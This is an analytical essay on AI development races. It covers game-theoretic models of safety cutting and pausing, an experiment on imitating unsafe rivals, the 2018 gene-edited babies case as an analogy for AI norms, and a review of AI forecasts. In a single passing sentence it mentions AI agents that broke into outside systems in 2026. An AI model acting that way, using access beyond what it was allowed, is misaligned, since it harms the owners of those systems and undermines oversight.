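If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but how safely it works depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up must lower its own to *s* − Δ to draw level. It will not do so if that would be worse for it than letting the leader win, which it values at *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* and still win. Between two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), the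 leader's safety level equals its lead, and the chance of disaster is about 52%.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Knowledge raises the danger because teams that learn they are weak cut safety to improve their chances. This would matter little by itself, since teams that learn they are strong could take more care. But the cuts bring the weak teams' scores close to those of the strong teams. When two bitter rivals each know their own capability, their possible scores span 0.75 instead of 1.5. A small cut in safety is then twice as likely to change who wins, so the strong team makes cuts too. When teams also know each other's capabilities,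 the danger comes from close races, in which the leader can take almost no precautions without losing the lead.

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that information about capability is dangerous. Their figures support this much better for a team's knowledge of itself than for its knowledge of its rivals. When two teams are bitter rivals, learning their own capability doubles the chance of disaster, while learning each other's adds only two percentage points. At the lower level of enmity, learning about rivals slightly reduces the danger. The safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capability, is probably unattainable today, because a developer with a working system to test knows far more about its own strength than teams did in 2013.

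Reducing enmity helps more than hiding information does. Halving enmity removes the danger for two teams that know nothing about either team's capability, and cuts it by at least a third in the other two-team cases. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreement on common aims. Merging teams usually helps too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks.

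Averages also hide how much the risk depends on the gap in capability between rivals. If two bitter rivals know each other's capability, a lead of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance. Disclosing capabilities can therefore reduce the risk in one race and raise it in another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study unequal capabilities in races between countries that each divide their resources between performance and safety. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compares unknown, private and public capabilities and focuses on how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race is as decisive as possible, since the highest score wins by any margin.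 When a narrow lead gives only a slight advantage, rivals have less reason to cut corners to get one.

### Ignorance of conduct

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce their model of firms that may be unable to stop even though they all want to.

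Two firms improve their technology at a steady speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. While either firm continues, a disaster may strike and wipe out both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and each keeps earning from the technology it has. In the simplest case, disaster arrives at a constant rate λ. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's technology improves. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

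If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing raises the firm's future profits at rate α but risks losing all of them at rate λ. If λ is larger than α, the firm prefers to stop too. In that case, stopping would be easy if each firm could see the other's decisions immediately and knew the other was rational, because whichever stopped first could count on the other to follow.

Fudenberg and Koh then drop both simplifying assumptions. When a rival stops, the firm notices only after a random delay, which averages 1/ω. The firm also doesn't know whether its rival is rational, which has probability *p*, or is a type that never stops. The probability *p* is the firm's trust in its rival, which the August 2026 version of the paper calls "perceived rationality".

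A firm's choices then depend on the values of five outcomes. The values below are multiples of the firm's current rate of profit, and the last column uses the paper's illustrative numbers (*r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and ω = 0.5).

| Outcome for the firm | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *R*: both firms race until disaster | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| *A*: it stops alone and the rival never does | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |
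| *F*: it stops first and the rival follows on noticing | (1 + ω/*r*)/(*r* + λ + β + ω) | 3.24 |
| *W*: the rival has stopped, and it continues until it has confirmed this | (1 + ω/*r*)/(*r* + λ − α + ω) | 5.45 |
| Both stop together | 1/*r* | 10 |

These formulas follow from the rule that a stream of profit that starts at 1 and shrinks at a total rate *k* is worth 1/*k*. When both firms race, discounting and the risk of disaster shrink the stream at rate *r* + λ, but profits grow at rate α − β. A firm that stops alone loses the growth and still suffers from its rival's progress. In the *F* and *W* rows, somebody may notice a stop at any moment, at rate ω. From then on, both firms are safe and each unit of profit is worth 1/*r*, which adds the extra term in the numerator.

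Suppose the firms agree to stop on a particular date. A firm that keeps its word gets 10 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if it is not. A firm that secretly continues until it has confirmed its rival's stop gets 5.45 or 1.18. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if *p*(10 − 5.45) is at least (1 − *p*)(1.18 − 0.74), which requires *p* to be at least 8.7%. In symbols, the threshold is

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*R* − *A*)/(1/*r* − *W*).

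Stopping first, with no agreed date, is a bigger gamble. The firm gets 3.24 if its rival is rational and later follows, and 0.74 if it never does, whereas racing is worth 1.18 in either case. The threshold is

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*R* − *A*)/(*F* − *R*),

or 17.4% in the example.

When trust is below 8.7%, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, racing forever and stopping immediately are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 17.4%, racing with certainty is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would do better by stopping first.

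The improvement above that level is gradual. Fudenberg and Koh show only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most (threshold odds ÷ actual odds)², where the odds are those that a rival is rational. That limit is 71% when trust is 20%, 24% when trust is 30%, and about 4% when trust is 50%.

The thresholds of 9% and 17% describe when a rational firm would stop racing, but disaster remains very likely at those levels because one firm's stopping doesn't prevent it if the rival never stops. If each firm is independently rational with probability 17.4%, the chance that both are is 3%, so disaster follows at least 97% of the time. A rational firm still stops because racing will soon end in disaster anyway, so it loses little by stopping alone and gains a great deal if the rival stops too.

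Fudenberg and Koh state that *r* must exceed α − β, but in the example *r* is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. The mismatch appears in both the July and August versions of the paper. It does not seem to affect the thresholds, because the risk of disaster keeps the value of racing finite as long as *r* + λ exceeds α − β, which it easily does here. Raising *r* to 0.3 satisfies the stated condition and changes the thresholds to about 19% and 47%. The three regions remain, but the firms need much more trust.

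### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

A firm thinking of stopping first always benefits if its rival notices the stop sooner. In the example, if the average delay is more than 15 units of time, racing for ever is an equilibrium even between firms that trust each other completely, because the first to stop would lose too much ground before the other responded. When detection is fast and both firms know the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm would still rather stop second, so both race past the point where they should have stopped, by roughly the same order as the delay.

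When two firms agree to stop on a set date, either can carry on in secret, planning to stop once it has confirmed that its rival has. Faster detection makes this more tempting, because it shortens the time the firm risks disaster after its rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops, because each is waiting to confirm that the other has.

With the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds move as follows. The last column is for firms whose trust in each other is 8.3%.

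| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping and racing are both possible |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Both firms always race |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both firms always race |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Certain racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The agreement to stop together therefore fails when the delay is halved from 4 to 2. Halving it twice more, to 0.5, makes it worthwhile to stop first instead. The chance that two rational firms race for ever could still be as high as 89% at that delay, but it is at most 39% with a delay of 0.1. If the firms' trust is below about 4.7%, even instant detection won't stop the race.

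This exception applies only at low trust, where a fairly small increase in trust would make more difference than any change in detection. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm faces no penalty for carrying on past the agreed date. A contract that fined firms for stopping late, or inspectors who could make both firms stop at the same time, would remove much of the reason to wait. Still, the result suggests that the 2026 proposals for slowing down together need more than quick reporting.

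It also helps explain why Armstrong and his co-authors reached such a different view of information. In their model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so information can show them only whether the race is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can make its restraint depend on the other's actions, which it must therefore be able to see.

### Firms that can slow down and start again

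Permanent stopping is a strong assumption, since a company that pauses its training can usually resume. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), each of two firms can choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen, and the risk does not fall as the firm gets further ahead.

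In this model, pausing no longer removes the danger at once, because a firm that has run ahead of safety remains dangerous until safety catches up. Pacing means holding capabilities to a speed that safety can match. Two firms whose capabilities are level with safety would then both advance at speed *g*.

Whether pacing suits the firms jointly depends on how much profit they give up. If *h* is the hazard they would face by racing from the safety level, they do at least as well by pacing together when

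*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the risk they avoid, and the right side is the growth in profit they forgo. If α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *g* = 0.6, pacing is better for both once the hazard exceeds 0.1 per unit of time. Neither firm considers harm to the public in this comparison. Fudenberg and Koh note that holding back would be easier for a firm that did.

Even if joint pacing would benefit every firm, each might still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race, and they find two cut-off values for the hazard. Below the lower one, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Between the two, both are equilibria. Above the higher one, the firms can sustain pacing, and racing together is no longer an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour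 pacing. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium at some hazard levels.

Outside help could do most in the middle region, where the firms could pace without anyone forcing them, but only if each expects the other to do so. A credible public commitment might be enough to change those expectations. Where the hazard is too low to make pacing an equilibrium, encouragement won't work, and somebody would have to change the firms' profits or penalties. A hazard too low to restrain a firm that cares only about its own profits may still be far too high for everyone else.

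Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies often have internal systems more advanced than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor risk. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking away more tempting. This nearly reverses the lesson of *Racing to the Precipice*, because firms here check a rival's conduct by seeing its capabilities. The assumption that internal systems create no risk is doubtful, as the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 illustrate. If unreleased systems are already dangerous, secrecy also hides that danger.

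### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave like the consistent calculators that equilibria describe. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them to act as companies developing a competing technology. The analysis covers 338 people, of whom 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

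In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so the average was nine. Players saw each other's previous choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A round paid as follows:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
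|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

This design strongly rewards a small amount of cheating. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other player also always chooses Safe, each earns 59. If the other player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and faces at most a 10% chance of a setback, even in the most dangerous group. The cheater's expected earnings rise to about 99. If both players always choose Unsafe in that group, each can expect to earn only about 7.

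The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The findings about rivalry came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The most consistent finding was that players tended to imitate a rival's Unsafe choice. If two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would switch to Unsafe by 1.8 to 1.9. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

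The result in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (*p* = 0.048, where *p* measures how easily chance could produce such a result) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again. Fear of falling behind may well explain some of these choices, but the experiment gives better evidence that people copy a rival who cuts corners.

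Even that evidence shows only an association, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved alone. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas carelessness with AI could hurt rivals and bystanders too. People may be more or less careful when others would share the consequences.

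To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population that tends to copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 10%, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival, and at 90% it starts with Safe and then copies. The model fits the participants' behaviour best when it includes a lot of randomness.

### Numbers nobody has measured

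None of the rates in these models comes from data on AI companies, and the units of time are arbitrary, even though the models produce thresholds as precise as 8.7%. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, a race produces a disaster after one unit of time on average, while a firm takes an average of two units to notice that its rival has stopped. If the disaster took ten years on average, noticing would take twenty, and a firm would notice its rival's stop before the disaster only a third of the time. Real detection is probably much faster relative to the danger, but nobody knows by how much.

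The models of conduct also have only two firms, with identical profits. A firm facing nine rivals needs all of them to stop. If their decisions were independent and everything else in the example stayed the same, 8.7% trust in the whole group would require about 76% trust in each rival. A government-run laboratory may also have goals with little connection to profit. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another 2026 model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, which suggests that managing the race may depend as much on economics as on technology.

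Whether firms stop racing also depends on the kind of danger they face. In the July version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that remains after every firm has stopped. A firm then has a reason to stop only if continuing would increase the risk, so a severe but constant danger no longer leads any firm to stop. A higher level of background danger prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

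The least realistic assumption may be that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. In the example, a firm wants to stop alongside its rival only if it puts λ above 0.5. Suppose one firm thinks λ is 1 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The second will keep racing whatever the first does, so to the first it will look like the kind of rival that never stops. But the second firm is acting rationally, and it may be right about the danger. Better monitoring would confirm that it was still racing but give it no reason to stop. Evidence about the danger might give it a reason, but experts are still far from agreeing on how great the danger is.

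## The gene-edited babies of 2018 and the norm they broke

In 2015, geneticists came much closer to agreeing about a danger in their field than AI experts have about the dangers of AI, but within three years one researcher had created gene-edited babies.

Gene editing means changing chosen stretches of DNA in living cells. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers showed how to adapt CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, to do it. An edit to a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but an edit to an embryo can affect every cell of the resulting child, who may pass it on to later generations. Biologists call the second kind germline or heritable editing.

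### What the 2015 summit said

In December 2015, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), its twelve organisers supported laboratory research on embryos, provided that nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. They called it irresponsible to go further until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Even then, regulators would have to oversee it.

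The organisers worried that an edit might hit the wrong part of the genome or change only some of an embryo's cells. Its effects might also depend on the child's other genes and environment, in ways nobody could predict. Once an altered gene entered the population, it would be hard to remove and would not stay in one country.

The statement was not binding. It acknowledged that each nation regulates activities on its own territory, and the summit's chairman, the biologist David Baltimore, made clear that the group had chosen not to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*. Any legal force had to come from national rules. *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law* (van Beers, 2020) found that most legal systems prohibit or severely restrict heritable editing, and *New breakthroughs may bring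 us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) counts 70 countries with laws against it.

In the United States, a clause in the federal budget barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications for trials of heritable editing, so nobody could lawfully run one. A legal scholar interviewed by Scholastica traced the clause to news that Chinese researchers had edited non-viable embryos earlier in 2015, rather than to the summit. In April of that year, the National Institutes of Health had also said it would not fund gene editing in human embryos. In China, two ministries had issued guidelines in 2003 that ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out that these were not legally binding.

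The norm became less clear in early 2017, when a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were necessarily vague.

### From recruitment to birth

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had trained in the United States. He owned or part-owned several biotechnology companies, so being refused a research grant would not necessarily have stopped him. The fullest account of his project is *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for the journal *Science*.

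In January 2017, He Jiankui told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before resolving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to a private hospital in Shenzhen for ethical approval to create gene-edited people. The application carried seven signatures, including one from the chairman of the hospital's ethics committee, a former director of one of He's companies. The hospital later said that the committee had never met about the project and that someone had probably forged the signatures.

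That month he began recruiting couples through an AIDS charity in Beijing. In each couple the husband had HIV and the wife did not. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, so that the children would resist infection. The clinic would wash the virus out of the sperm before fertilisation, so the fathers were not going to infect their children even without the edit. Couples who had suffered from the stigma of HIV might still want the extra protection.

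The first two couples attended a 50-minute consent meeting on 10 June 2017. The form described the project as AIDS vaccine research, and Chen and colleagues doubt that the couples understood the risks or that their consent was fully voluntary. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other people take their blood tests. Eight couples enrolled. Marchione, who broke the story of the births for the Associated Press, reported that the team altered embryos for seven of them.

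By January 2018, the team had transferred an edited embryo to one woman without success. In early April, He Jiankui emailed his former supervisor at Stanford, Stephen Quake, under the heading "Success!" According to a report carried by Pulse Uganda, he wrote that a woman was pregnant after a transfer ten days earlier. Twin girls were born that autumn, in October according to Cohen and in November according to Marchione's report and the later court case.

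The edits failed to give either girl the natural variant of CCR5 that protects some people from HIV. In one girl, the team altered only one of her two copies of the gene, so even He Jiankui accepted that she would not be protected. Chen and colleagues also report unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA.

### Ten months before the public knew

He Jiankui and Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist, planned to announce the births and publish a scientific paper a month or two after a second international summit, which was due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November. But He Jiankui had entered the project in an official Chinese register of clinical trials without telling Ferrell. A reporter, Antonio Regalado, found the entry, and MIT Technology Review (2018) published the story on 25 November. The Associated Press then reported the births, and He Jiankui released videos defending the work.

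| Event | Time before disclosure |
|---|---|
| Application for ethical approval, 7 March 2017 | 20 months |
| First consent meeting, 10 June 2017 | 17 months |
| First transfer of an edited embryo, by January 2018 | About 10 months or more |
| Transfer that led to the twins, late March 2018 | 8 months |
| Birth of the twins, October or November 2018 | Less than 2 months |

At least about ten months therefore passed between the first implantation and disclosure. The lag might have been much longer if He Jiankui had not wanted recognition. A clinic selling the procedure quietly would have had no reason to register a trial or hire a publicist.

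### The people who knew

Ferrell listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before it became public. They included senior scientists in China and the United States.

Several of them objected in private. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write the 2017 report, spent more than half an hour in January 2018 explaining why the project was wrong. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, replied to news of the pregnancy that the experiment put the child's health at risk. Mello asked to be left out of further updates but stayed on as an adviser. Quake's reply to the same news began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!", though he said that he had discouraged the project and, when that failed, urged his former student to get proper ethical approval.

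Others were closer to the work. Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, attended the first consent meeting. Deem's lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children. A 2022 update to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a report that Deem regularly received data about the participants, which he denies. Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, was at the same meeting but told Cohen he was chatting about something else and did not know of any plan to implant embryos.

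They kept quiet for various reasons. Porteus assumed he had changed He Jiankui's mind. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, hoped that staying on friendly terms would let him slow the project down. Neither man knew it had already started. The Columbian's *Chinese scientist told U.S. Nobelist about gene-edited babies* reports that He Jiankui had asked Mello to keep the pregnancy confidential. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) describes others who said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended.

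If each of the 60 people who kept quiet had independently had even a 5% chance of going public, the chance that all of them would stay silent was only about 5%, so their silence probably had shared causes. Scientists normally treat letters about unpublished work as private, and someone who exposes a colleague may lose future collaborators. A foreign scientist also had no obvious authority to report to. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed creating one.

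Chen and colleagues think that earlier disclosure could have prevented the twins' birth, or at least the second pregnancy. This is plausible because the project stopped as soon as it became public. But some of the 60 learned of it only after the twins' mother was pregnant. By then, disclosure would have been too late to prevent the implantation and would have put a frightened couple in the news.

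### The response

Condemnation came swiftly, much of it from China. According to *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019), 122 Chinese scientists signed an open statement against the work. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, first published an article celebrating the work as a historic breakthrough, but soon deleted it.

He Jiankui defended himself in Hong Kong on 28 November and revealed that a second woman was pregnant. Two days earlier, the organisers had asked him whether he understood the principles in the 2017 report and a similar British one, and he answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, thought the episode showed that scientific leaders had failed to draw a clear enough line. Richard Hynes, who helped write the 2017 report, replied that nothing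 in it permitted what He Jiankui had done. Hynes is right about the text, since the project met no urgent medical need and lacked proper oversight, but the vague criteria made it easier for He Jiankui to convince himself that he had met them.

In January 2019, investigators in Guangdong province announced that He Jiankui had forged ethics papers and evaded supervision in pursuit of fame and profit. They published no supporting documents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, found it inconceivable that the Chinese government had not known, but he inferred this from the extent of its surveillance and offered no direct evidence.

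On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. *Human genome editing* reports that two embryologists who worked with him, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, also pleaded guilty and received lighter sentences. The offence was practising medicine illegally, because China had no law that made implanting an edited embryo a crime. An amendment to its criminal law made this a crime in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. China also set up a national ethics committee for science and drafted rules that would require the national government to review high-risk procedures.

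Better rules have not fixed hospital oversight. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026) describes an experimental treatment that did not involve heritable editing. The hospital's ethics committee approved it without receiving all the safety information it had requested. A child in the study died in March 2025, and the committee stopped the study within days. But the researchers left the death out of the paper they published in February 2026, and the city investigated only after journalists at *Science* connected the death to the study.

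Internationally, the response was less severe. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit still considered heritable editing too risky but declined to call for a ban. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that they thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Several leading scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, soon called in *Nature* for a moratorium.

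### Whether the norm recovered

The first open challenge came from Denis Rebrikov, a Russian molecular biologist in Moscow. In June 2019, he told *Nature* that he was considering implanting embryos with an edited CCR5 gene, this time in women with HIV. He later turned to an inherited form of deafness, which he hoped to prevent in the children of deaf couples. Rebrikov said he would not implant an embryo without official permission. That October, Russia's health ministry said that allowing this would be premature, in line with the World Health Organization's position. Rebrikov continued his laboratory research but has not announced a pregnancy.

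This is fairly good evidence that the norm still had some force. A researcher with the skill and desire to repeat the experiment waited for permission, and his government refused it. But Russia refused before the Shenzhen verdict, so fear of prison cannot have been the whole explanation. Public outrage, and the fact that someone else had already claimed to be first, may have mattered as much.

Some fertility clinics were less deterred by the scandal. Hou reports in *Fertility Clinics Sought Advice from Scientist Who CRISPRed Babies* that one in Dubai wrote to He Jiankui within weeks, in December 2018, to ask for help with gene editing, and that others sent similar requests. He Jiankui had already discussed a "genetic medical tourism" business, based in China or perhaps in Thailand, where he thought the rules might be looser. If a norm depends on national laws, people can evade it by working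 in the most permissive country with a capable clinic.

Commercial interest has since grown. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 conference in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed new reproductive technology. Some hoped to prevent disease, and others to produce more intelligent or resilient children. By the end of that year, three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

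NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin's laboratory in New York. The company takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests whether its editing tools can safely correct mutations that cause disease. Tie thinks it may be time to reconsider the ban on using edited embryos to have children. Origin's work is at an early stage, and the 2015 norm allowed laboratory research of this kind.

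The technology has improved too. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, even the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer technique, base editing, can change a single letter of DNA. Hunt reports that two studies in 2026 used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision, though scientists warned that serious obstacles remain.

In May 2025, three professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. ISCT (2025), one of the three, argues that heritable editing has not been shown to be safe, that few patients would need it as other therapies improve, and that there is no ethical agreement on it. The call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. The societies repeated the call that November in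 response to companies' efforts to normalize heritable editing (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

Better tools weaken the 2015 norm because it opposed use only until editing was safe and had broad societal consensus. If base editing eventually proves safe, the case against using it will rest on the lack of consensus, and the summit never said how to measure it. A company could cite a favourable opinion poll as evidence of consensus, and its opponents could dispute that by citing the laws of 70 countries.

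### How far the case applies to AI

The events of 2018 show that a norm with overwhelming support among researchers may still fail to restrain one of them. They also cast doubt on the idea that sharing opinions is enough to overcome the unilateralist's curse, since He Jiankui heard strong objections from people he respected and went ahead anyway. An AI company that writes its own safety policy and judges its own compliance can deceive itself in a similar way. Its employees may also notice problems long before outsiders do and have nowhere safe to report them.

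The consequences differed from those people fear from AI. Three children were born from edited embryos, counting the child of the second pregnancy, and the medical risks fall on them and any descendants. Even a harmful edit would take generations to spread widely. On the timescale that matters for AI, reckless heritable editing is therefore not a weakest-link problem, because patients of careful clinics remain protected even if another clinic is careless.

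The experiment also gave He Jiankui no advantage that other scientists had to match. His edits offered little medical benefit, and nobody lost patients or funding by refusing to copy him, so other researchers gave up very little by condemning him. But AI developers may lose customers to a rival that is less careful. The recovery of the gene-editing norm is therefore weak evidence that a norm among AI developers would recover after a similar breach.

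Violations would probably also be harder to detect in AI. He Jiankui needed embryos, willing couples, a clinic and a nine-month pregnancy, and he meant to announce the result. An AI developer can skip a safety test without involving anyone outside the company, and has a strong commercial reason to keep that secret. A government determined to hide a programme, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons, could conceal far more than a company could.

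Gene editing could come to resemble AI more closely if commercial competition puts pressure on the norm, which has not happened yet. If a start-up finds a country that lets it sell edited embryos, and parents believe the children will be healthier or cleverer, clinics that refuse to sell them will lose business.

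## Forecasts of AI progress and how they fared

Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, but many have published forecasts for specific dates, and some of those dates have passed. The forecasters predicted AI's test scores a year ahead fairly well, but were less accurate about how much money the technology would make and which risks it would bring.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that developers use to test their models.

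| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
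| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24% when some people answered. The revenue forecast was the worst miss. The survey had given forecasters an old figure, but even if they had tripled the correct one, about $6.4 billion, they would have reached only $19 billion. Yet these forecasters expected rapid progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

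They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. That alone is weak evidence of bad judgment, but many of them had also doubted that models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 probably reached that level by the end of the year.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as those who expected them later, so those results are weak evidence of which group is right about the long run. Other annual forecasts have a mixed record too. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025.

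In 2026, one set of forecasts was nearly out of date before the forecasters had finished answering. The forecasts were about the time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed 80% of the time.

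In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

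The experts' answer implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, as METR had estimated in 2025. But in January 2026 METR had reported a doubling time of about three months for models released since 2024. The experts may have missed the newer figure or expected the faster pace to fade. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on the January figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, after companies had shifted much of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

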